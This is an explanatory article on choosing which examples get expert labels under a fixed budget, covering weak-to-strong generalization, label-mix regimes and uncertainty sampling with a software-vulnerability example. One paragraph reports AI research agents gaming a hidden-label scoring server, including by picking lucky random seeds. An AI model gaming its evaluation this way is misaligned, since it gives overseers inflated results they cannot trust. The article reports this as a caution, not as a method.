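# Choosing which examples receive gold labels under a fixed labelling budget

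## The problem: many weak labels and a few gold ones

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that already have an answer, called a label. A simple rule, a hurried annotator or a small language model can label a huge dataset for very little money but get many of the labels wrong. An expert gets nearly all of them right but may need hours for each one. Many projects therefore have cheap labels for every example but only enough money for accurate labels on a small part of the dataset, and must choose which part. Researchers call making that choice active learning, and they call training on unreliable labels weakly supervised learning. The problem here belongs to both fields.

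### One case: does this function contain a security flaw?

Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, give the example of a short C function that sets aside 64 bytes of memory, reads a length from incoming data, and copies that many bytes into the space. An attacker can set the length to 65,535, which makes the copy overwrite memory far beyond the 64 bytes. The repair adds a check that rejects any length greater than 64.

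Suppose a company wants a model that detects whether a function contains a security flaw. A cheap way to get training labels is to collect old code changes that fixed a security problem and mark every function they touched as vulnerable. But these changes often touch callers, tests and unrelated code too. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, used language-model agents and testing tools to re-examine all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three widely used datasets. They confirmed 57.2% of the labels and corrected 19.0%. Almost all the rest remained undecided after the agents examined them, so the true error rate is probably higher than 19%. An earlier audit by Risse and colleagues, which Zhang and Chen cite, took 100 supposedly vulnerable functions from each of three datasets and found real vulnerabilities in only 39, 47 and 65. Automatic code analysers are another cheap source of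 labels, but *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that critics fault them for raising many false alarms.

A reliable answer takes far more work, because someone has to rebuild an old version of the program, find an input that reaches the suspect line, and watch what happens. Zhang and Chen report that, according to Google's documentation for its OSS-Fuzz testing service, writing a single test harness takes several hours of manual work. Nong and colleagues mention a benchmark whose makers went through roughly 2,500 sources and 448 catalogued vulnerabilities and ended up with 23 that had a working exploit. Agents are now reducing this work, but it still takes more than reading a change log.

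The label taken from the code change is a *weak label*, which is cheap but often wrong. Whatever produces it is the *weak supervisor*. The expert's verdict is a *gold label*, and the number of gold labels the company can buy is the *gold budget*. The weakly labelled functions form the *pool*, and those that also receive a gold label form the *trusted set*. The *strong model* is the more capable model that is trained on both kinds of label.

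A "gold" label is one that everyone agrees to treat as correct, though it may still be wrong. When two reviewers checked a sample of the VulValidate decisions without seeing the agents' verdicts, they supported 90% to 92% of the confirmations. The labelling budget should cover every gold label, including the seed labels, which are the first few collected to start the selection. *Hidden Cartographer* (2026), which selects examples for experts to answer, assumes a pool of *M* inputs and an annotation budget much smaller than *M*, and it counts the seed labels against that budget. If the budget is 300 labels, a method that needs 100 gold labels before it can choose anything has 200 left.

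The running example is a pool of 10,000 yes/no items, which the reader can picture as functions. The weak labels are 80% correct, so 2,000 are wrong, and nobody knows which. The gold budget is 300 labels.

Correcting 300 labels is not enough to clean the dataset. If the company draws 300 items at random, about 60 of them will have a wrong weak label. Correcting those leaves 1,940 errors and raises the share of correct labels from 80% to 80.6%. Even if every gold label went to an error, which no selection rule could achieve, 1,700 errors would remain and 83% of the labels would be correct. The gold labels can therefore matter much only if they change what the strong model learns from the other 9,700 items.

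### Weak-to-strong generalization

A model trained on labels that are 80% correct often ends up more than 80% correct. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) studied this effect at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using models from the GPT-4 family. They worried that people may one day have to supervise systems whose work they cannot reliably judge. Their experiment used a small model in place of the fallible human and had three steps.

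1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels, then collect its predictions on examples it has not seen. For the language tasks they split each dataset in half, trained the small model on one half and took its predictions on the other half as weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those weak labels.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on correct labels instead, to find out how good it could have been.

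The large model from the second step was almost always more accurate than the small model that supplied its labels. Burns and colleagues suggest this is because pretraining has already given the large model good internal representations of the task. The weak labels only have to bring out an existing ability, and labels with mistakes can do that.

The most obvious way for this to fail is that the strong model imitates the weak supervisor's errors. If the supervisor marks every piece of test code as vulnerable, a strong model may well learn that pattern because it is easy. Burns and colleagues did find imitation, as their strong models agreed with the weak supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. In the running example, only 8,000 of the 10,000 weak labels are correct, so a strong model that agreed with 90% of them would repeat at least 1,000 of the 2,000 errors.

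To measure how far a strong model gets past its supervisor, they defined *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) / (strong ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

If the weak supervisor scores 80% on held-out test items, the strong model trained on its labels scores 86%, and the strong model trained on correct labels scores 92%, then PGR is (86 − 80) / (92 − 80) = 0.5. PGR would be 0 if the strong model trained on weak labels only matched its supervisor, 1 if it matched the model trained on correct labels, and negative if it scored below its supervisor.

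PGR is a ratio, so the accuracy gain it represents depends on the gap between weak accuracy and the ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports a weak accuracy of 83.80% and a ceiling of 93.40% in one of its settings, so a PGR gain of 0.1 there equals just under one percentage point. If the gap were two points, the same gain would equal 0.2 points, which would be too small to distinguish from noise in most experiments.

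Burns and colleagues' results varied widely by task. On 22 language datasets, the largest strong models often recovered more than half of the performance gap (a PGR above 50%). On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could pass 40% when the supervisor and strong model were closer in size. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer, PGR was usually around 10%. The results also depended on the training method. When the supervisor and strong model differed most in size, changing the training objective to reward the strong model's own confident predictions raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

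The basic setup gives the strong model no gold labels. It uses correct labels to train the weak supervisor and the ceiling model and to score the test, but Burns and colleagues say that nobody would have these labels in the situation they care about. That assumption is reasonable for work that no human can judge, but too pessimistic for the function with the 64-byte buffer, which an expert can be paid to judge. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) makes this point against the setup and uses the same example of subtly insecure code.

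A side experiment in the OpenAI work suggests that weak and gold labels complement each other. Burns and colleagues used gold labels to train a linear classifier on a strong model's internal activations. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% when the model had first been fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on gold labels. The experiment did not concern budgets, but it fits the idea that a model can learn most of a task from weak labels, leaving less to learn from gold ones.

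Newer work raises the question of whether gold labels are needed at all. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, score each weak label for reliability and filter the training data by that score. They report that strong models trained this way match, and sometimes beat, models trained on ground truth in world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine AI agents work on the problem at Anthropic. In five days the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a dataset of chat preferences, where two of the researchers had reached at most 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four earlier methods.

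The second result is weaker evidence against buying gold labels than it first appears. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against hidden correct labels, and each score revealed a little about those labels. Wen and colleagues report that the agents gamed the score in several ways, including by picking lucky random seeds. The models were also small, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and when the team tried one of the best ideas on a production model, the gain was half a point, within the noise. A company also needs some gold labels to check whether weak labels are enough for its own task.

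### The general loop

Most methods for spending a gold budget follow the same four steps.

1. Train a model on the weak labels.
2. Score every item in the pool with a selection rule.
3. Buy gold labels for the items the rule picks.
4. Retrain with the gold labels, and return to the second step if there is budget left.

Mallen and Belrose used a single pass in which they fine-tuned a strong model, Llama 3 8B, on labels from a much smaller one, then fine-tuned it further on gold labels for the items where the strong model's predictions were least decisive. They counted both training and validation examples against the budget. They note a practical drawback, which is that the experts cannot start labelling until the first stage of training has finished. The budget must also be split between weak and gold labels, and the best split depends on the budget's size.

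Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a multi-round version that Google uses to find ads that break its policies. A language model with no special training first labels a large set of ads as, say, clickbait or benign. The system then clusters each group separately. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, it finds pairs of nearby ads with opposite labels and sends them to human experts. If there are too many pairs for the review budget, it selects those that cover more of the data. The system uses some of the expert labels for evaluation and the rest for fine-tuning. The rounds continue until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving.

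Methods differ most in the second step, where selection rules fall into three broad kinds. Uncertainty rules pick the items for which the model's predicted probabilities are least decisive, meaning closest to 0.5 for a yes/no question. Error-seeking rules pick the items whose weak label is probably wrong. One common clue is disagreement between models, which *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used to direct expert attention when labelling transcripts of tutoring sessions. Coverage rules pick items so that the trusted set includes examples similar to those in every region of the pool. The Google procedure combines uncertainty and coverage.

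### Why random sampling is the comparison that matters

Krause and Chang measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing about 100,000 crowdsourced examples with 250 to 450 expert-labelled ones raised the kappa of a model with 3.25 billion parameters from 0.36 to 0.56 on one task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the other. A model with 1.8 billion parameters showed essentially no improvement in agreement, so its only benefit was the smaller dataset.

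The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from the choice of ads, because the labellers and the class balance changed along with the selection. The crowdsourced labels were worse (their kappa against the experts was 0.59 on one task and 0.41 on the other), and about 95% of them were benign, while the expert set was about 40% positive. Isolating the effect of selection would have required a comparison with the same number of expert labels on ads drawn at random. Those labels might have done badly, since fewer than 1% of ads in live traffic are clickbait and 450 random ads would contain only four or five, so selection may account for most of the gain.

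That missing condition is the *random baseline*, which uses the same training method and gold budget but draws the items uniformly at random. Any difference in outcome from this baseline, beyond chance variation, is due to the selection rule.

Random sampling is also a stronger baseline than it sounds. It needs no scoring model that might be wrong, and it automatically gives large regions of the pool their share of gold labels. *Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL* (2026) tested ways of choosing which examples to label for a model that turns plain questions into database queries. One selection rule beat random sampling by about 0.02 on a zero-to-one score in some runs, but in another, with 50 labels, both scored 0.500. In one comparison, a stratified random draw, which samples at random within groups, matched or beat the algorithm the paper proposes. The examples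 were used in a prompt and not to train the model, so the sizes of these differences may not carry over to training. Even so, when a paper omits the random baseline, readers have to take much of the benefit of its selection method on trust.

A selection rule can beat random selection by reaching higher accuracy with the same budget or the same accuracy with fewer labels. If 300 random gold labels bring the strong model to 88% accuracy, a better rule might reach 90% with 300 labels, or 88% with 200, which is a *label saving* of one third. Neither gain helps the company estimate how many of its 10,000 weak labels are wrong. Random selection is hard to improve on for that purpose. From 300 random items, the company could estimate the error rate at about 20%, give or take 4.5 points at 95% confidence. If an error-seeking rule had chosen the 300 items, half of their weak labels might turn out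 to be wrong, and the company would be badly mistaken to conclude that half the labels in the pool are wrong too.

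## Deciding what the gold labels will do and how many to buy

The company should decide how it will use the gold labels before it picks a rule for selecting the 300 functions to send to its experts, because different uses favour different examples. It can use gold labels to replace wrong weak labels, fine-tune the strong model in a second stage, set weights on the weak labels, learn where the weak supervisor errs, or measure accuracy.

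### Replacing wrong weak labels

Suppose the company buys *k* gold labels for a pool of *N* items, and a share *w* of the chosen items have a wrong weak label. The share of correct labels in the pool then rises by *kw/N*. Under random selection, *w* is the pool's error rate of 20%, so 300 labels add only 0.6 percentage points. If half the items a rule selected had wrong weak labels, 300 gold labels would correct 150 of them and bring the pool to 81.5%. To reach 90% by random selection, the company would have to buy 5,000 gold labels.

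If gold labels simply replace weak ones, the chosen examples need only have wrong weak labels. Replacement makes sense when the labels themselves are the product and the budget can grow until they are good enough. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem by sending each item to a fast language model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert, depending on how uncertain the item is, while keeping the labelling error under a chosen limit. It reports a 78.51% cut in annotation cost on common benchmarks. A company that can afford gold labels for only 3% of its pool cannot choose its error limit this way.

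Corrections also have little influence in training. If the strong model trains on all 10,000 labels with equal weight, the 300 gold labels supply 3% of the training signal.

### Uses that affect the rest of the pool

The simplest way to give gold labels more influence is to train on them last. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small language model, RoBERTa-base, on weak labels and then on a few gold ones. On eight English datasets, this equalled or beat two much more elaborate methods, even when those methods were also followed by fine-tuning on the gold labels. Other ways of combining weak and gold labels did considerably worse.

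Zhu and colleagues also varied the share of second-stage gold labels that agreed with the weak label for the same item. Accuracy was highest when around 50% agreed, and it fell substantially once more than 70% did. They suggest that an agreeing label may reinforce a bias the model has learned from the weak labels, while a contradicting label helps to undo it. In the running example, about 80% of 300 random gold labels would agree with the weak labels, so second-stage training gives some reason to look for items that the weak labels get wrong. The set does not have to consist only of such items, although sets that did also gave decent results on most of the datasets. The weak labels in this study often came from simple rules such as text patterns, and the model was tiny by current standards, so the 70% figure may not hold when the weak labels contain a language model's subtler mistakes.

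Reweighting uses the gold labels as a trusted set and gives more weight to the weak labels that help the model do well on it. The trusted set has to resemble the data the finished model will be used on, because a set full of borderline functions would produce weights suited to borderline functions. One of the elaborate methods that Zhu and colleagues tested used reweighting. It gained little from a second stage of fine-tuning on the same gold labels, and it got worse on two datasets, possibly because the reweighting had already used most of the information in those labels.

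The company could also train a separate model to predict which weak labels are wrong. To build their reliability scores, Uzunoğlu and colleagues run the weak supervisor on questions with known answers, record its internal activations, and train a small network to predict from the activations whether the supervisor was right. In three of four settings, 95% to 98% of the labels they kept for training were correct. In the fourth, a set of hard mathematics problems, 69% were. If a filter could pick out 5,000 of the company's weak labels that were 95% correct, the strong model would train on 250 errors, compared with 1,000 in a random 5,000. That is 750 fewer errors, while replacing 300 labels could remove at most 300.

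An error predictor needs examples of right and wrong weak labels from every region where the supervisor might fail. A random sample of 300 would contain about 240 right labels and 60 wrong ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained on many more labels, taken from related datasets such as a large multiple-choice exam benchmark, and then applied the predictor to new datasets. On world-knowledge questions, their strong models were statistically indistinguishable from models trained on correct labels in five of eight settings, better in one and worse in two. The predictors became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It remains unclear how well a predictor would work with only 60 examples of errors.

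Measuring accuracy requires a random sample, or at least one in which the company knows each item's chance of selection (its inclusion probability). The company has to measure accuracy to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. When Zhu and colleagues made those decisions with weak labels, the methods they tested barely beat the weak labels themselves. The methods did better when gold labels were used, but about 30 gold labels per class, or 60 in total for a yes/no task, gave most of the benefit. Further gold labels were usually more useful for training.

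Not all methods for making measurement cheaper help here. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, combine a few ordinary labels with many "complementary" ones, in which an expert only rules out one wrong answer. Ruling out one answer is easier than finding the right one among many, but in a yes/no task the two are equivalent. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) divides a budget between types of human judgment to minimise the variance of the final estimate, but that division may not be best for training a model.

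### How much to spend on each kind of label

Mallen and Belrose studied how many labels of each kind to buy with a fixed sum of money. They used Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, as the weak supervisor for Llama 3 8B. The tasks were yes/no versions of standard language tasks, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct.

They first trained the weak supervisor on 8,000 correctly labelled examples, then collected its predictions on those examples and up to 50,500 new ones. The strong model's weak and gold stages used separate examples, and each stage ended when its validation results stopped improving. They priced a gold label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10, invented figures that serve only to set the ratio, and repeated the analysis with weak labels at $0.50 and $0.01. EleutherAI, both authors' research group, had already found with the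 same two models that the strong one consistently outperformed its supervisor across 21 datasets.

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes as the budget grows, here with weak labels at $0.10.

- In the *quantity-dominant* regime, up to $64, the best plan was to buy only weak labels. The buyer could not afford enough of them to teach the model everything they had to offer, so the next dollar did most good there.
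- In the *mixed* regime, from $256 to $512, the buyer could afford enough weak labels that more of them added little, but not enough gold labels to train on those alone. The best plan was a large number of weak labels followed by some gold ones.
- In the *quality-dominant* regime, from $1,024, the buyer could afford enough gold labels to do without weak ones.

Selection can matter most in the mixed regime, because selection requires a model competent enough to choose examples and a gold budget small enough that each label matters. Mallen and Belrose tested this by using uncertainty sampling to choose the gold labels after the weak stage. The table shows average accuracy on three datasets, with the share of weak labels in brackets.

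| Budget | Random gold labels | Uncertainty sampling | Random gold labels, with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70 ± 2% (all) | 70 ± 2% (all) | 75 ± 2% (all) |
| $257 | 77 ± 2% (0.9) | 79 ± 1% (0.9) | 77 ± 3% (0.9) |
| $1,025 | 82 ± 2% (0.3) | 82 ± 2% (0.9) | 84 ± 1% (0.3) |
| $4,097 | 87 ± 1% (none) | 87 ± 1% (none) | 88 ± 1% (none) |

At $257, a weak-label share of 0.9 implies about 135 gold labels and 1,217 weak ones (135 × $1 + 1,217 × $0.10 ≈ $257). The share is rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, which would mean between 164 and 89 gold labels. The budget is also a cap, so the best run may have cost less. The total includes validation labels, so the model trained on fewer than 135 gold labels.

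Most of the benefit came from combining weak and gold labels rather than from choosing the gold labels by uncertainty. When weak labels cost $0.50, the best accuracy for $257 without a prompt was 63%. That budget could have gone entirely on gold labels, so 257 gold labels alone gave at most 63%. When weak labels cost $0.01, a budget of $65 could buy up to 6,500 of them, and these gave 74% with no gold labels. Adding about 135 random gold labels to a large weak set therefore raised accuracy by about three points, and choosing them by uncertainty raised it by another two. If those last two points are real, selection increased the gain from the gold labels by more than half.

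### How far to trust the two-point gain

The gain was measured over three random seeds, and the error bars overlap. If the ± figures are standard deviations of the three-dataset average, the standard error of the difference is √(1²/3 + 2²/3), or about 1.3 points. The two-point gap is then about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in five. The standard error would be smaller if Mallen and Belrose computed a standard deviation for each dataset and then averaged them. Rounding adds uncertainty, because accuracies that round to 79 and 77 could differ by one to three points.

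Each figure in the table is also the best result from any mix of labels within the budget. Picking the best of several noisy results makes a method look better than it is. If five mixes were equally good and each average had a standard error of 1.2 points, the best of the five would on average appear about 1.4 points too high. This affects both columns, so it needn't favour uncertainty sampling, but it makes a small difference between them less trustworthy. A company also has to choose its mix in advance. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), which studies how to divide a budget between two kinds of training data, found that the ranking of mixes could change from one budget to the next with fewer than 5,000 examples.

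The table compares the selection rules at only two budgets, showing a gain at $257 and none at $1,025. At $65 the best plan bought no gold labels, so there was nothing to select. At $4,097 it bought no weak labels, so there was no weakly trained model to select with.

The $1,025 result is poor evidence that uncertainty sampling saves gold labels. Uncertainty sampling reached 82% with a weak share of 0.9 and about 540 gold labels, while random selection used about 980 to reach the same score. But a third method, which changed the weak-stage training objective and drew its gold labels at random, also reached 82% with a weak share of 0.9. Several mixes were about equally good at that budget.

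The gain also disappeared when weak labels cost $0.50 each. With a budget of $257, uncertainty sampling scored 62 ± 3% and random selection 63 ± 4%. The best mix at that budget would have contained only about 420 weak labels and 47 gold ones, and a model trained on so few weak labels may have produced uncertainty scores too poor to identify the examples worth a gold label. When weak labels cost $0.01, the two-point gain remained, but every figure for budgets of $257 or more was identical to the one at $0.10. Both sets of figures probably came from the same runs, so the result at $0.01 does not independently confirm the gain.

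A cheaper change to the training raised accuracy more at most budgets. Mallen and Belrose put two weakly labelled examples before each question in the prompt and fine-tuned the model on these prompts. This raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at $65 and from 82% to 84% at $1,025, without extra gold labels, but made no difference at $257. The labels on the prompt examples hardly mattered, which suggests that the examples mainly showed the model what kind of task it faced. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* gives the same explanation for why prompts with random labels may help.

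Mallen and Belrose suggested combining the prompt with uncertainty sampling but did not test the combination. If the prompt and the selected labels both help by making the task clearer to the model, their gains will overlap. A company testing whether selection is worth the effort should therefore use its best prompt with the random baseline.

The study's costs also exclude the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak supervisor, which at $1 each would have cost almost twice the largest budget. Excluding them is reasonable if the supervisor represents a tool that already exists, such as a code analyser. A company that had to train its own supervisor would pay much more for weak labels than the study assumes.

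### What changes with stronger models

Stronger models seem to need fewer gold labels. Mallen and Belrose repeated the weak-then-gold training, without the selection test, on a large exam benchmark with weak labels that were 70.2% correct. Neither 256 nor 1,024 gold labels reliably elicited Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but they elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's knowledge. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. This comparison is confounded because OpenAI's training procedure may differ and the model had already gone through extra training that could make exam questions easy. Still, if a model can learn the task from ten gold labels, a selection rule can save very few. Stronger models might still need hundreds of gold labels on harder tasks.

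These results are from 2024, and the closest later work is on a related question and uses different models. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) looked for the gold budget at which adding weak labels starts to do harm. Their weak supervisor was BiomedCLIP, a 400-million-parameter model that matches medical images to text, and they trained smaller image classifiers on mixtures of its labels and expert ones. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one.

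On images of lymph-node tissue, a classifier trained on ten gold labels scored 0.579, and adding 50,000 weak labels raised the score to 0.846. But adding the weak labels lowered the score from 0.868 to 0.851 when the classifier had 100 gold labels, and from 0.970 to 0.874 when it had 5,000. Weak labels began to lower the score at between 20 and 50 gold labels on skin images and between 250 and 500 on chest X-rays.

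Xu and colleagues explain the crossover with a simple model. When a classifier trains only on *n* gold labels, its avoidable error shrinks roughly as α/*n*^β, where α and β depend on the task. A very large set of weak labels removes the error that comes from having too little data, but leaves a floor δ that comes from the supervisor's systematic mistakes. The two are equal when

*n* = (α/δ)^(1/β)

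For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, 100 gold labels leave 10 points of avoidable error and 400 leave 5. If the weak labels also leave 5 points, the crossover is at 400 gold labels. A company with 300 gold labels should keep the weak labels, because without them it would have 5.8 points of avoidable error.

The crossover depends on the kind of mistakes in the weak labels as well as on their number. Xu and colleagues compared BiomedCLIP's labels on the tissue images with correct labels randomly flipped to the same 27% error rate. With 100 gold labels, the classifier scored 0.847 using BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.958 using the randomly flipped ones. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of examples, whereas the model learns a wrong rule from consistent ones. On the chest X-rays, the randomly flipped labels scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower than BiomedCLIP's, partly because flipping at that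 rate produced false positives that outnumbered the true cases of rare diseases. Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, compared four kinds of labelling error in satellite images at equal overall label quality and found that random shifts in position did the least harm on all nine datasets.

In the security example, marking every touched test and caller as vulnerable is a consistent mistake. Gold labels that expose such a pattern could correct how the model treats many similar functions at once, whereas a gold label that corrects an isolated slip changes little beyond that item.

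The crossover points may not transfer to language models, for two reasons. First, Xu and colleagues trained on weak and gold labels together and weighted each label equally, so 50,000 weak labels could outweigh 100 gold ones. Training on gold labels last should reduce that harm. Second, their trained classifiers were smaller than the supervisor, and weak labels alone only brought them to about the supervisor's performance. A strong model can surpass its supervisor, which lowers the floor δ and moves the crossover to a larger gold budget. But it also learns faster from gold labels, which moves the crossover back toward a smaller budget. Neither this study nor the satellite one tests which effect is larger in a large language model.

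Some projects avoid the question by using one kind of label. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), which matches catalogued software flaws to the techniques that attackers use, had expert labels and cheap ones derived from a chain of cross-references. It evaluated both, then trained only on the expert labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training with no human labels can match or exceed human supervision on a range of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* warns that such methods may fail where a model has absorbed a common human mistake. Widespread misconceptions about secure code would be an example.

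### Dividing a budget of 300

The company in the running example already has its 10,000 weak labels, so it does not have to choose between buying more of them and buying gold labels. If each weak label had cost a hundredth of a gold label, the weak and gold labels together would cost $400 at Mallen and Belrose's price for a gold label, which is between the budget at which selection seemed to help and the one at which it did not. If each had cost a tenth, the total would be $1,300, and their results suggest that the company would have done better to spend it all on gold labels.

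The company should set aside about 60 random gold labels for validation, since Zhu and colleagues found that the benefit of adding more levels off around there. It could then buy another 60 at random and train the strong model on those alone, to see whether the weak labels are needed. Xu and colleagues propose adding weak labels only when the model trained on gold labels scores below the weak supervisor on the same validation items. Their rule gave the right answer in all 30 cases where the difference was statistically significant, and in 39 of 42 overall. When the strong model can surpass its supervisor, it is better to compare the gold-trained model with the strong model trained on weak labels, because the company would be giving up the latter by using gold labels alone.

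Sixty validation labels can settle the choice only when the scores are far apart, because an accuracy of 80% measured on 60 items is uncertain by about 10 points either way. When the scores are close, the company can keep the weak stage and train on gold labels last. Zhu and colleagues found that with 50 gold labels per class, the weak stage still helped, but by less than one percent on six of the eight datasets. The company can use the 60 trial labels in the second stage, which leaves 180 to allocate with a selection rule.

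## Selecting the examples a model is unsure about

The company has 180 gold labels left to allocate. The oldest common rule is uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale proposed in 1994. It assigns labels to the items where a model's predictions are least certain, on the reasoning that a model learns little from a label it could already predict.

### Three ways to measure uncertainty

Suppose a model gives each possible label a probability, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the largest and second largest. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) names three standard scores:

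- Least confidence is 1 − *p*₁, and the rule picks the items with the highest values.
- Margin is *p*₁ − *p*₂, and the rule picks the items with the lowest values.
- Entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, summed over all labels, and the rule picks the items with the highest values.

The scores can disagree when there are more than two labels. Suppose a model sorts functions into "buffer overflow", "memory leak" and "no flaw".

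| Score | Item A (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | Item B (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | Item picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| Margin | 0.01 | 0.10 | A |
| Entropy (natural log) | 0.74 | 1.09 | B |

For item A, the model assigns almost no probability to one label and about equal probability to the other two. For item B, it assigns slightly more probability to one label than to the others, and no label is close to zero. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes margin as focusing on confusion between pairs of labels and entropy as focusing on confusion among all of them.

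In a yes/no task, the three scores always produce the same ranking because each depends only on how far the probability is from 0.5. The company can therefore use any of them. *Multilingual Hope Speech Detection* (2025), which sorts text into two classes, adds the 20 items with the highest entropy in each round. Ranking by margin would have selected the same 20.

Even with more labels, the choice may matter little. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), least confidence and margin both ended at 63.4% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for random sampling. Margin reached 61.8% after three quarters of the labelling, so it saved almost a quarter of the labels.

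### Which model's uncertainty to use

The company could score the pool with the weak supervisor, the strong model before any training, or the strong model after training on the weak labels.

Using the weak supervisor's uncertainty takes the least extra work, since its probabilities may already be stored with its labels. These probabilities indicate which weak labels are unreliable, but not whether the strong model would make the same mistakes, so some gold labels may go to items that the strong model already gets right. A supervisor that is just a rule, such as "mark every function this change touched", produces no probabilities.

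If the weak supervisor is a language model, the company can read the probabilities it assigns to the words "yes" and "no", or ask it to state its confidence. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which examines the risks of using language models to annotate text, uses stated confidence in two ways. The first is to send people the texts with the lowest confidence. The second is to train a small model to predict annotation errors from the annotations and the stated confidence, so that it can learn how confidence relates to error. Stated confidence ranks texts only coarsely, because a model may report 90% for thousands of them, and the company then can't use the score to choose among those texts.

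Scoring with the untrained strong model takes one pass over the 10,000 items and shows which ones it is still unsure about after pretraining. However, the model may be unsure only because it has not understood the task, which a better prompt or a few weak labels could fix. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can answer. It then trains the strong model on its own answers to those questions and on weak labels for the rest. The method beat its competitors on three benchmarks, and the classifier also worked on new tasks and difficulty levels. A company could use the same kind of classifier to avoid buying gold labels for questions the strong model can already answer.

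Scoring examples after training the strong model on the weak labels requires a full training run, but it comes closest to measuring what the model still has not learned, which is what the company cares about. Mallen and Belrose got their two-point gain using this kind of score. *Label Less, Learn More* (2026) describes a system for labelling satellite images in orbit that recomputes least confidence after every round of training, so that the scores reflect the current model.

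All these scores depend on calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the items it gives a 70% chance of being vulnerable, 70% are. In a yes/no task, uniform overconfidence doesn't change the ranking. If every 0.6 becomes 0.8 and every 0.4 becomes 0.2, the same items are still closest to 0.5. Bias towards one answer does more harm. If the model adds 0.2 to every probability, the items it puts at 0.5 have a 30% chance of being vulnerable, while the items with a true 50% chance appear at 0.7 and don't get gold labels.

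Weak training also distorts the model's probabilities, because the model learns to predict the weak label rather than the truth. If the supervisor flips 20% of labels at random, an item whose true probability of being vulnerable is *p* receives the weak label "vulnerable" with probability 0.2 + 0.6*p*. This moves every probability towards 0.5 by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. Consistent mistakes, such as marking all touched test code as vulnerable, do change the ranking, because they can push a probability near 1 when the right answer is near 0.

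### Ambiguity that a label cannot remove

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the model has not yet learned enough to answer, or that the input does not contain the answer. For example, a function that copies data without checking its length is safe if every caller checks first, but the function's text does not show whether they do. An expert who reads the whole program can label that function correctly, but another function with almost the same text may need the opposite label.

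One way to separate the two cases is to train several versions of the model and compare their predictions. If all of them give 0.5, the item is probably ambiguous. If half give 0.95 and half give 0.05, the two groups fit the data in different ways, and a gold label would show which is right. The BALD score measures this disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is 0 when every version gives 0.5 and about 0.49 (0.69 − 0.20) when the versions split as above.

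In the comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, BALD did less well than its logic would suggest. It ended at 62.8%, which beat random sampling but fell below the 63.4% of the simpler scores. This may be because disagreement among a few models is a noisy measurement, or because the dataset contained few hopelessly ambiguous items. Models trained on the same weak labels may also agree on the same mistakes.

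Whether to label ambiguous items depends on the goal. If a share θ of a group of functions is vulnerable, an estimate of θ from *n* labels has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/*n*, which is largest when θ is 0.5. A company that wants to know the share should therefore label more examples from ambiguous groups. If it wants accurate yes/no answers from the text alone, more labels will not raise the model's accuracy above 50% on a group of functions that look alike and are evenly split between vulnerable and safe.

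### How many labels uncertainty sampling can save

In *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, Mussmann and Liang (2018) asked why uncertainty sampling saves most of the labels on some datasets and none on others. They measured *data efficiency*, the number of labels needed to reach a given error with random sampling divided by the number needed with uncertainty sampling. A data efficiency of 3 means that uncertainty sampling needs two thirds fewer labels.

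They argue that the saving for logistic regression, a simple classifier that draws a straight boundary between two classes, depends on the error of the best classifier the method could reach.

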